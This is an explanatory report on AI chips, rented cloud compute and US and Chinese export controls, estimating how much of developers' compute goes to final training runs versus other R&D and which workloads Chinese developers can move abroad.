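# Moving AI development workloads abroad, and how far cloud-access export controls slow frontier training

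## AI chips, rented computing power and export controls

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers do most of their work on specialised chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the fastest ones to China, but developers that cannot buy these chips can often rent them. For example, engineers in Beijing can send work over the internet to chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Japan, a practice known as remote access. US export controls largely did not cover remote access until 19 November 2026, when a rule requiring a licence for it came into force.

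How much a cloud-access export control hurts a developer depends on what work the developer was doing abroad, because different kinds of AI development work place very different demands on the machines and the network between them.

### Chips, clusters and how to measure them

An AI chip is a processor specialised for multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, doing thousands of these operations at once. Many AI chips descend from the graphics processing units (GPUs) in video-game computers and are still called GPUs. The H100, released by the American company Nvidia in 2022, has become the standard chip for comparison. Nvidia lists it with 80 gigabytes of memory and a power draw of up to 700 watts, and sells it in servers containing four or eight of the chips.

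A cluster is a group of such servers connected by a network fast enough for all the chips to work on one job. Clusters range from a few dozen chips to hundreds of thousands. Amazon's site for the AI developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, is among the largest. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that the site has the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and a capital cost of $35 billion.

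In AI, "compute" means the computing power that developers use to make or run models. Its basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, and the size of a job is the total number of FLOP it takes. A chip works faster at lower precision, such as when it stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16.

US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. For the H100, Nvidia's specification gives 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with an asterisk. The asterisk refers to sparsity, a shortcut by which the chip skips numbers that a programmer has set to zero in a regular pattern. Without it the figure halves, as Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page points out, to about 990 trillion. TPP ignores the shortcut,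 so the sum is:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

At 8 bits the chip performs twice as many operations, about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 is again about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length thus puts chips that favour different precisions on one scale. But TPP rates a single chip and doesn't measure how many chips a customer has or how well the network connects them. For a large training run, both matter as much as each chip's speed.

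### Training, reinforcement learning and inference

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. A developer feeds the model an input, compares its output with the correct one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the difference. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* explains that with text, the input can be part of an existing passage and the correct output is whatever comes next. The biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in this way. This first and broadest stage of training is called pretraining.

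Training a frontier AI model on a single chip would take far too long. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). One H100 chip running at its full 16-bit speed would take about 670 years to do that many. Ten thousand H100s averaging 40 per cent of full speed would take about two months.

Those ten thousand chips have to exchange data throughout training. In standard training, groups of chips hold identical copies of the model, and each group works out adjustments from its own batch of text. The groups then combine their adjustments and update every copy before starting the next step. Chips within a group also have to pass intermediate results to each other during every step, because large models do not fit on one chip. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters, which at two bytes each fill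 810 gigabytes, more than the memory of ten H100s.

Chips training a model together must exchange large amounts of data, which is why so much money goes into the connections between them. Nvidia's NVLink, which connects nearby H100s, carries up to 900 gigabytes a second per chip, compared with 128 for the standard connection inside a server. InfiniBand, another fast network, links servers to each other. A set of adjustments as large as Llama 3.1-405B would take a second or two to send over NVLink, but almost eleven minutes over a 10-gigabit internet line. A step in a large training run typically lasts seconds, so thousands of expensive chips would be idle for most of those eleven minutes. Engineers can make the exchange smaller or less frequent, but doing so has drawbacks. A job's coupling is how much data its chips must exchange and how often. Ordinary pretraining is among the most tightly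 coupled AI workloads.

Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics or programming problem, and a checking program or another model scores the attempt. A training step then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each scored attempt is called a rollout. The chips that update the model's parameters must exchange data constantly, but rollouts can usually run independently of each other.

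Inference means running a finished model to get output from it, for a paying customer or for the developer's own researchers. Generating rollouts for training is also inference. One copy of a model runs on anywhere from one chip to a few dozen, and copies that answer different requests need to exchange little data. A developer can therefore spread inference over many modest clusters, which it cannot easily do with pretraining.

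In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that modern AI uses a variety of methods, but that they mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. If he is right, a developer without enough chips for a large pretraining run can make up only part of the shortfall in later stages of training.

### The size of frontier runs

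Frontier developers, those with the most capable current models, rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates it from what they disclose, either the number of chips and the length of the training run or the number of parameters and the amount of training text. When neither pair is public, Epoch AI infers compute from the model's benchmark scores. In a check on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the weaker estimates in the table indicate little more than an order of magnitude.

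| Model | Developer and year | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's rating of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | low precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta, 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | high precision |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI, 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | speculative |
| Grok-3 | xAI, 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | high precision |
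| Grok 4 | xAI, 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | rests on vague company statements |

Training Grok 4 took about 24 times as much compute as training GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to running 100,000 chips for a little over three months. At rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour, that chip time would cost about $490 million. These figures are less certain than they look, because together they imply that the chips averaged more than half of their full 16-bit speed, which is high for such a large run unless part of the work ran at 8 bits.

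Epoch AI's summary of its findings still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, though larger runs may be undisclosed. The same summary estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. If that rate continued from Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 would be well above 10²⁷ FLOP. Runs of Grok 4's class are no longer rare if the trend has held. Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

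At this rate of growth, a cluster that could just complete one year's largest training run could complete only a fifth of the next year's in the same time. But a large cluster has many other uses. Lee (2025) reports in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Developers use such capacity for experiments as well as for training the models they release.

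### Who owns, operates and uses the chips

A customer renting compute signs a contract for a number of chips over a period, receives login details, uploads its code and data, runs the job and downloads the result, while the chips stay where they are. The result of a training run is a file of parameters, which the customer can copy to other machines. Providers charge by the chip-hour, and the price of a one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. Large customers commit for longer, and much of the capacity under development in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years, according to Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*.

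Several companies can stand between a chip and the person using it. One may own the building and lease out space, power and cooling. Another may own the servers and run them as a cloud service, and a third may rent those servers to train a model. The user may be in a different country from all of them. The provider can in principle see what its customers run but, as Tan notes, providers generally say that they do not monitor it, partly to protect customers' privacy. The provider can also cut off a customer's access, which it could not do if the customer had bought the chip and taken it away.

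American AI developers, like Chinese ones, rent computing power. Cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. It spent a reported $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and ended that year with the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that this was perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute. Ownership is far more concentrated than use, with five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding around 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025.

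Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. These shares are based on where the hardware was delivered rather than who uses it, so China's 10 per cent excludes computing power that a Chinese company rents in Johor or Osaka.

### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

American export controls apply to hardware. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs them, began to require licences for exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment, and restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers. Its stated aim was to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance, including AI models that could help design weapons. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security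 (2023) revised the technical thresholds, extended the chip controls to more countries and confirmed a presumption of denial for licence applications for China. It was more lenient towards most other destinations, except where the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. This exception was meant to stop Chinese firms from getting round the rule simply by buying through foreign subsidiaries. They could still rent chips from other companies abroad, because the rule covered shipment and ownership and had little effect on a chip lawfully exported to, for instance, a Malaysian owner and kept there. Tan writes that BIS could have attached conditions on remote use to the export licences for such chips, but historically did not. It had even less power over data centres inside the United States, because a sale between companies within the country is not an export. Tan suspects that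 the restraint was partly deliberate, because rental kept customers for American technology, gave Washington some view of what Chinese developers were doing, and left it able to threaten restrictions later.

Supporters of tighter rules find it illogical to forbid the sale of a chip but allow the rental of its computing power. Their logic is hard to fault, but how much difference a rental ban would make, including how long it would delay the next frontier training run, is a separate question. The answer depends on which parts of AI development a company can move to a foreign data centre, and on how easily it can split work on the same model between chips at home and abroad.

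## What developers spend compute on, and what "non-core" means

The final training run, which produces the version of a model that a company releases, is seldom the largest use of AI compute, though it is the best known. Developers also use chips to test ideas, produce training data, evaluate models and answer users, and these uses together take far more compute than final runs.

### The work that goes into a model

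Before a developer commits thousands of chips to a run lasting months, its researchers try their ideas on smaller models. They might change the mix of training text or the layout of the network, train one model with the change and one without it, and compare the two. They repeat promising trials on larger models because some improvements fade as models grow. Developers also train models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) count all of this as research and development (R&D) compute outside the final training run.

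The final run can include a middle stage, between pretraining and reinforcement learning, that extends the length of text the model can handle and teaches it the basics of using software tools. Z.ai, a Beijing developer also known as Zhipu, describes this stage in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The company budgets compute for each stage separately because the benefit of adding more differs between them.

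Synthetic data is text, code or solved problems that models generate for training. At Z.ai, one model writes a solution and another reviews and tests it. Programs then check that the code compiles and runs, a model judges the result again, and people check samples. Nearly all of this uses computing power, even when the material fails the checks and is never used for training.

Reinforcement learning needs practice tasks, and Z.ai builds many of them with AI agents, which are models that work through long jobs using software tools. Some agents turn real professional work into tasks, and others attempt each task to confirm that it can be solved. Evaluation also uses chips, since developers test successive versions of a model on large sets of problems to choose between designs and to check a model before release. Inference for users begins at release and continues as long as the company offers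 the model.

### OpenAI's compute in 2024

Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute between these kinds of work. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 split from press reports about documents the company showed investors that September. The reported figures were $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was one year's portion of a sum that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brought the total to $2 billion. It did not know how OpenAI distinguished training from research, so it combined them into $5 billion of R&D compute.

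Epoch AI then estimated what the final runs had cost, model by model, for models that OpenAI released or announced up to the end of March 2025. Most of the total comes from GPT-4.5. For that model Epoch AI used a range of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric middle of each range gives:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

For the other models, including GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, Epoch AI estimated the number of FLOP and converted it into rental costs. All the final runs came to about $500 million, or a tenth of spending on R&D compute and about 7 per cent of the $6.8 billion spent on all compute, including inference.

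The estimated cost of GPT-4.5 ranges from about $130 million, with every input at the low end, to about $1.2 billion, with every input at the high end. The range for Sora Turbo's training compute spans a factor of a hundred. But even $1.2 billion is less than a quarter of the $5 billion spent on R&D compute, so GPT-4.5's cost would have to be well above its range for final runs to account for most of that spending.

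The spending total is also uncertain, because the investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024. The assumption about accounting periods makes a fairly small difference. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years, final runs made up about 8 per cent of R&D compute.

A larger problem is that Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5 are not very consistent. If the chips ran at 35 per cent of full speed, the chip-hours in the calculation above would amount to about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three times Epoch AI's separate estimate of the model's training compute. If that lower estimate is right, the run cost closer to $110 million, and final runs accounted for only about 4 per cent of R&D compute.

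Inference has grown since then. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. The R&D share may have been somewhat larger. TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2025 went to Microsoft. If all of that paid for compute, it would be 65 per cent of the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute that year. The two figures may not cover the same things, however.

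The size of the final training run can also be a poor guide to the total compute used to develop a model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and was projected to spend about $9 billion in 2025.

### Accounts from MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic

Z.ai and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Denain and Wu used these to repeat the OpenAI calculation. They took each company's R&D compute spending over four quarters and compared it with the cost of final runs for models released over a period starting one quarter later, because companies pay for a run some months before the release. To turn a model's training compute into money, they used this formula:

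cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed, in FLOP per second, that the chips achieve on average. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and less for reinforcement learning, then ran 50,000 random draws to see how the uncertainties combined. Final runs came to 22.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai.

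The MiniMax result depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02, whose training might have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 per cent, but this figure is too low because the R&D total still includes the experiments for Hailuo.

The R&D totals may also be too low. Denain and Wu put MiniMax's R&D compute from October 2024 to September 2025 at $141 million. MiniMax's draft listing document reports training-related cloud costs of $142.4 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone, and the company's 2024 figures imply another $37.5 million for the last quarter of 2024. If the total is therefore about $180 million, final runs would be roughly 18 per cent of R&D compute instead of 22.6 per cent.

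The figures for Z.ai have a similar problem. Denain and Wu put its compute spending at $216 million for the year to June 2025, while Epoch AI, in a separate comparison, gives $183 million for the last six months of that period. The definitions may differ, since Denain and Wu count only fees to outside providers, not hardware that Z.ai owns. If their total is too low, Z.ai's final runs also took a smaller share than 12.3 per cent.

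The table sets R&D compute against inference, with OpenAI's 2024 figures for comparison.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

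MiniMax's row is the most reliable. The company has no training clusters of its own, as ChinaTalk points out, so its cloud bills cover nearly all its compute. Anthropic's row is more speculative. For R&D compute, Epoch AI used the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training. It estimated inference spending from a reported gross margin of 40 per cent, which implies $2.7 billion of costs on $4.5 billion of revenue, but some of those costs may not have been for inference.

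Inference is taking a growing share at the Chinese companies too. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) puts the cost of sales, which is mostly inference, at $95.8 million, up 258 per cent on a year earlier. R&D expenses rose 139 per cent to $296.9 million, mainly because of cloud services for training. At Z.ai, the cost of sales rose more than sevenfold over the same period, while R&D expenses rose by a third to about $317 million. Both companies still spent about three times as much on R&D as on the cost of sales, but R&D expenses include salaries, so this ratio isn't an exact division of compute.

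These are all shares of spending. Final runs probably take a larger share of the FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix faults or prepare the next trial. If final runs took 10 per cent of spending and ran at 35 per cent utilisation, and other R&D work ran at 15 per cent, final runs would account for about a fifth of the FLOP. Spending is the more useful measure for a developer that rents chips, because the developer also pays for idle time.

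### DeepSeek V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, released its V3 model in December 2024 and gave the cost of training it as $5.576 million. News reports often presented this as the cost of developing the model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates the figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million of the hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, the whole run would take about 57 days.

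The amount of computation follows from a standard approximation. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V3's final run used less than a tenth of the compute for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. DeepSeek's researchers said their cost figure excluded earlier research and trials of architectures, algorithms and data. If the final run took the same share of R&D compute as final runs did at MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI, DeepSeek's total R&D compute for V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. DeepSeek's actual share could have been higher or lower than at any of those companies. The published figure is still a useful estimate of the cost of repeating the run for someone who already had the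 training method and the data.

### Three meanings of "non-core"

Non-core compute is compute for any work other than the final training run of a released model. The final run includes every stage that sets the model's parameters, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and the rollouts generated for reinforcement learning. Experiments, unreleased models, synthetic data, evaluation, and inference for users are non-core.

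The definition of "non-core" does not imply that a job is small enough to fit in a modest data centre, loosely coupled enough to spread over distant sites, or so unimportant that a developer could lose it without much harm. The word can suggest all three, but a job can have any one of these properties without the others.

Developers may, for example, train a series of models to establish a scaling law, a formula that predicts from small models how well a larger one will perform. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, most of them small, and concluded that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they used. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and had taken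 about as much compute to train. Z.ai still cites the resulting rule of about 20 tokens per parameter as having corrected the industry's course.

Such a series is non-core, and each run in it is small compared with a final run. The chips within a run are tightly coupled, but separate runs need not exchange data, so a developer could place them in different data centres. The work is important because an error in the formula could lead a developer to use an entire final run to train a model of the wrong size.

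A large run that the developer never releases is also non-core, though it needs as many chips as a final run and an equally fast network. Such a run may be a failure that teaches the developer little, or it may be valuable. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a model of about two trillion parameters that was still in training. Meta had already used it as a teacher for Llama 4 Maverick, a smaller model that it released, and later postponed releasing Behemoth. If Meta had released Behemoth, the same chip-hours would have counted as core. Whether a run counts as core can therefore depend on a business decision made after most of the computing is finished, so the definition is a poor guide to what kind of data centre the work needs.

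Rollouts for a released model are the opposite case. They are core, because they help to set the model's parameters, but they are loosely coupled. They can also take up most of a reinforcement-learning budget. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter in use, while training on it takes about six. If the developer uses each token once, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP. But chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If generation ran at 5 per cent utilisation and training at 35 per cent, the chip time would be in the ratio:

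2 ÷ 0.05 : 6 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 40 : 17

Rollouts would then take about 70 per cent of the chip-hours, and more if the developer discarded some rollouts. These utilisation rates are only illustrative, but Denain and Wu also assume much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. The chips that generate rollouts need only occasional parameter updates, so a developer might be able to move this part of its core work abroad more easily than a large non-core run.

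### Where better methods come from

An algorithmic gain is a change of method that produces a better model from the same compute, as with Chinchilla. Most such gains probably come from non-core work. A final run is too expensive for trying many ideas, so researchers usually settle the method in earlier experiments. This is an inference from how developers work, since spending figures do not measure how much each kind of compute contributed to the result.

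More core compute can also improve a model without a new method. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and number of parameters as GLM-5.2, and that the only difference was another month of post-training on a larger scale. On the company's own coding evaluation, which no outside body ran, the model's completion rate for whole tasks rose by more than half. The extra training depended on non-core work, though, because agents first had to build and test the practice tasks.

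A company behind the frontier might also avoid many experiments by learning from the leaders. As Denain and Wu point out, ideas spread through publications and rumours, and a company can train its own model on the output of a better one. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing this, using more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models. If such learning replaced most experiments, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax's 22.6 per cent fits that prediction, though less well after the corrections above, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Epoch AI concludes that both companies still spend much more compute on experiments than on final runs, so learning from others has not removed the need to run their own experiments.

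By Denain and Wu's figures, a Chinese developer that kept its final runs at home and rented foreign chips for all its other R&D would do 77 to 88 per cent of its R&D computing abroad. If it divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2024, the share would be 90 per cent. If a government cut off the rental, the developer could still finish the run in progress at home, but it would have to use the same domestic chips to develop methods for its next model. How much that would slow progress depends on how much compute the experiments for that work need.

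## Which workloads can be moved to another country

A developer can move a whole job to another country without a fast link between the two countries. It sends the code and data before the job starts and fetches the results afterwards, while the heavy traffic between chips stays inside the foreign data centre. A fast link matters only when chips in different places work on the same job, as when a developer spreads one training run over several sites. Even pretraining, in which chips must exchange data constantly, can therefore move abroad if a large enough cluster is available to rent there.

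Whether it makes sense to move a particular job depends on five questions:

- How often must the job exchange data with work that stays at home?
- How much data has to cross the border?
- How much harm would it do if someone copied the model's weights (another word for its parameters), the code or the data?
- Does the same code run on the chips at home and abroad, or would engineers have to rewrite it?
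- What does the law at home stop the developer from sending out?

### Transfer times

Network speeds are in bits per second and file sizes are in bytes of eight bits, so the time for a transfer is:

time = bytes × 8 ÷ line speed

A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is a file of 2 terabytes (TB, or trillions of bytes). Over a line that carries 10 gigabits a second, sending it takes:

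(2 × 10¹² × 8) ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds ≈ 27 minutes

Training data is bulkier. The 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained V3 would fill about 59 TB at four bytes a token. To continue a half-finished run elsewhere, a developer needs a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's whole state. It holds the parameters, usually a second, more precise copy of them, and running averages that the training program uses to calculate the next adjustment. These commonly add up to about 14 bytes per parameter.

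| What the developer sends | Size | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million rollouts of 20,000 tokens | 80 gigabytes | 1 minute | 11 minutes |
| Weights of a one-trillion-parameter model | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Full checkpoint of the same model | 14 TB | 3.1 hours | 31 hours |
| Text on the scale of DeepSeek V3's | 59 TB | 13 hours | 5.5 days |
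| A larger data set with images and video | 80 TB | 18 hours | 7.4 days |

These times assume the developer has the line to itself and keeps it full. On a shared line they could easily double, but would still be short compared with the job. Sending V3's text over the faster line, for example, would add about 1 per cent to its 57-day final run. The developer could also keep the data abroad for later runs, or collect public web pages there in the first place.

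The weights of larger models could also be sent abroad within hours. In September 2026 Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Their weights would fill 10 to 20 TB and take 2 to 4.5 hours to send at 10 gigabits a second.

Transfers become a problem when a job needs them repeatedly. Suppose a developer generates rollouts abroad but updates the model at home. The rollouts are small, but the foreign chips need the new weights after every update or every few updates. If the trainer finished an update every five minutes and each copy took 27 minutes to arrive, the foreign chips would always be at least five updates behind. Engineers can send smaller or less frequent updates, but it is simpler to run the whole reinforcement-learning stage abroad.

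### Eighty terabytes in four suitcases

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives contained 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video clips, according to Huang and Lin's Wall Street Journal report, *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases of Hard Drives Abroad* (2025). The engineers' employer, an unnamed Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. At eight chips per server, that would be about 2,400 chips, slightly more than DeepSeek used to train V3.

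The engineers loaded the data onto the servers to train a model, and later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including model parameters. The model probably had far fewer than a trillion parameters, since 500 gigabytes holds at most 250 billion at two bytes each.

Reports differ on how much data the engineers carried. The original article gives 80 TB across all 60 drives, about 1.3 TB each. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* treats 80 TB as the contents of each drive, for a total of 4.8 petabytes (4,800 TB). TechRadar's *No AI GPU, no problem* gives the same total. The hard drives on sale at the time support the original figure. Six weeks before the flight, Seagate (2025) announced samples of a 36 TB drive, a capacity it described as industry-leading, and 60 of those would have held less than half of 4.8 petabytes.

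The correct figure of 80 TB makes the flight harder to explain. According to Huang and Lin, the engineers thought flying would be fastest because sending the data over the internet could take months. But 80 TB takes 18 hours at 10 gigabits a second and about a week at 1 gigabit. It would take two months only if the line averaged about 120 megabits a second. The company may have had a slow or unreliable connection out of China, or other reasons for avoiding the internet. Tom's Hardware adds that the company wanted to avoid attention online, but the only concealment Huang and Lin mention is from Malaysian customs, which is why the engineers divided the drives between four suitcases. The year before, they had carried all the drives in one piece of luggage.

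Preparation took far longer than the flight or a reasonably fast transfer. The engineers spent more than eight weeks refining the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected large changes to be difficult once the data had left China. The Chinese company also had to register a firm in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors. It had first used the data centre in July 2024 through a subsidiary in Singapore, but the data centre asked for a Malaysian customer after Nvidia and its vendors began to check more strictly who was using the chips.

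Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-centre company GDS, told Asia Times that companies export their data, train the model abroad and import it back. He expects such practices to defeat attempts at control. He describes the process correctly, but he is not a neutral observer, because GDS owns a quarter of DayOne, which runs data centres in Johor and elsewhere in Asia.

### Code for Nvidia and code for Huawei

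Developers can move a job to another country in a day, but moving it to another maker's chips can take months. Researchers write most AI code in a framework such as PyTorch, which passes each operation to software supplied by the chip's maker. Nvidia has supplied CUDA since 2007, and Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, supplies CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks) for its Ascend chips. Both include kernels, which are small programs written for a particular kind of chip that carry out an operation such as multiplying two tables of numbers.

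Code that uses only common operations can move from Nvidia chips to Huawei's Ascend chips with modest changes, because Huawei provides an adapter for PyTorch. Frontier training code usually relies on more specialized operations. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes custom instructions, written at a lower level than ordinary CUDA code, that move data between chips while the chips keep calculating. These have no direct equivalent on an Ascend chip, so engineers would have to write new kernels, tune them for speed, and check that the model still learns in the same way. Faults can be hard to detect, since a kernel with a small numerical error may run for days before the training visibly goes wrong.

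For a developer whose code already runs on Nvidia chips, renting more of them in Malaysia is much easier than switching to Huawei chips in China. Most Chinese groups prefer Nvidia chips for training but increasingly use Chinese ones for inference, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times. Inference is easier to move to Chinese chips because it takes less code than training, and engineers can compare the model's answers on both kinds of chip. The report describes DeepSeek, which had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the export bans, as an exception that trains in China. Huawei keeps a team of engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters to help adapt its chips and software for AI training, which it could hardly do for every developer.

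A company that rents Nvidia chips abroad and uses Huawei chips at home has to maintain code for both and know which experimental results apply to both. If one mix of training text produces a better model than another on Nvidia chips, it should normally do so on Huawei chips, because the arithmetic is almost the same. Results about speed are much less likely to apply to both. DeepSeek designed V3 so that each token would use parts of the model on at most four servers, because the connections between its servers were slower than those within them. On a cluster with a different network, another limit might be better.

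Chips also differ in the number formats they support. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C do not support natively. An experiment abroad that finds a good way to train in this format would therefore be of little use for a final run on those chips.

Scaling laws carry over better, provided that the developer uses the right compute figure. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter and six FLOP per parameter per token, a training run with N parameters takes:

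6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP

The best model size therefore grows with the square root of the compute. If a domestic cluster achieved only half the FLOP the developer had planned for, the best model would have about 29 per cent fewer parameters. The formula from abroad would still be correct, but the developer would need to measure the domestic chips' real speed before using it.

Reinforcement learning is harder to split between chip types. The training program uses the probability the model gave each token when it generated a rollout. Different chips and kernels round numbers differently, so the model may assign slightly different probabilities to the same text at home and abroad. Over thousands of tokens, these differences can make training less stable unless engineers correct for them.

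### China's limits on exporting data and models

China lets most ordinary data leave the country. Its internet regulator said in March 2024 that its limits on data exports apply only to personal information and "important data", JD Supra reports. Important data is, broadly, information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

A company must pass a government security assessment before it exports important data from China. According to Mondaq, a company that does not operate critical infrastructure also needs an assessment if, counting from 1 January, it sends out personal information on more than a million people or sensitive personal information on more than 10,000. An approval lasts three years. For personal information on between 100,000 and a million people, a standard contract or a certificate is enough, according to *How Can I Legally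 Transfer Data Out of China* (Sabio, 2025). Pillsbury says a company need not seek an assessment for important data unless the authorities have notified it or publicly announced that the data counts as important.

Developers should therefore be able to send source code, mathematics problems and most licensed text abroad. Large collections of web pages are less clear-cut because they name many people. The rules matter most when a developer adapts a model to a client's records. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that Chinese technology groups are not allowed to move private data out of the country, so training on a local client's data has to stay in China. The published rules are less absolute, since a company can apply for an assessment, but few clients are likely to want to wait for one.

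The government is now preparing a second set of limits, on the models themselves. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The licence requirement would cover the weights, key checkpoints, source code and architecture of leading models, along with methods for making training and inference faster. ChinaTalk (2026), in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, reads the draft as applying to any model that meets one of three conditions:

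- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten in a recognised comparison of, for instance, performance or use

ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model above the compute threshold on 20 October, and only four with two trillion parameters or more, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The ranking condition could cover many other Chinese models. Technology that a company has already published would be exempt, which helps Chinese developers because most of them release their weights, but their training code and data are usually secret.

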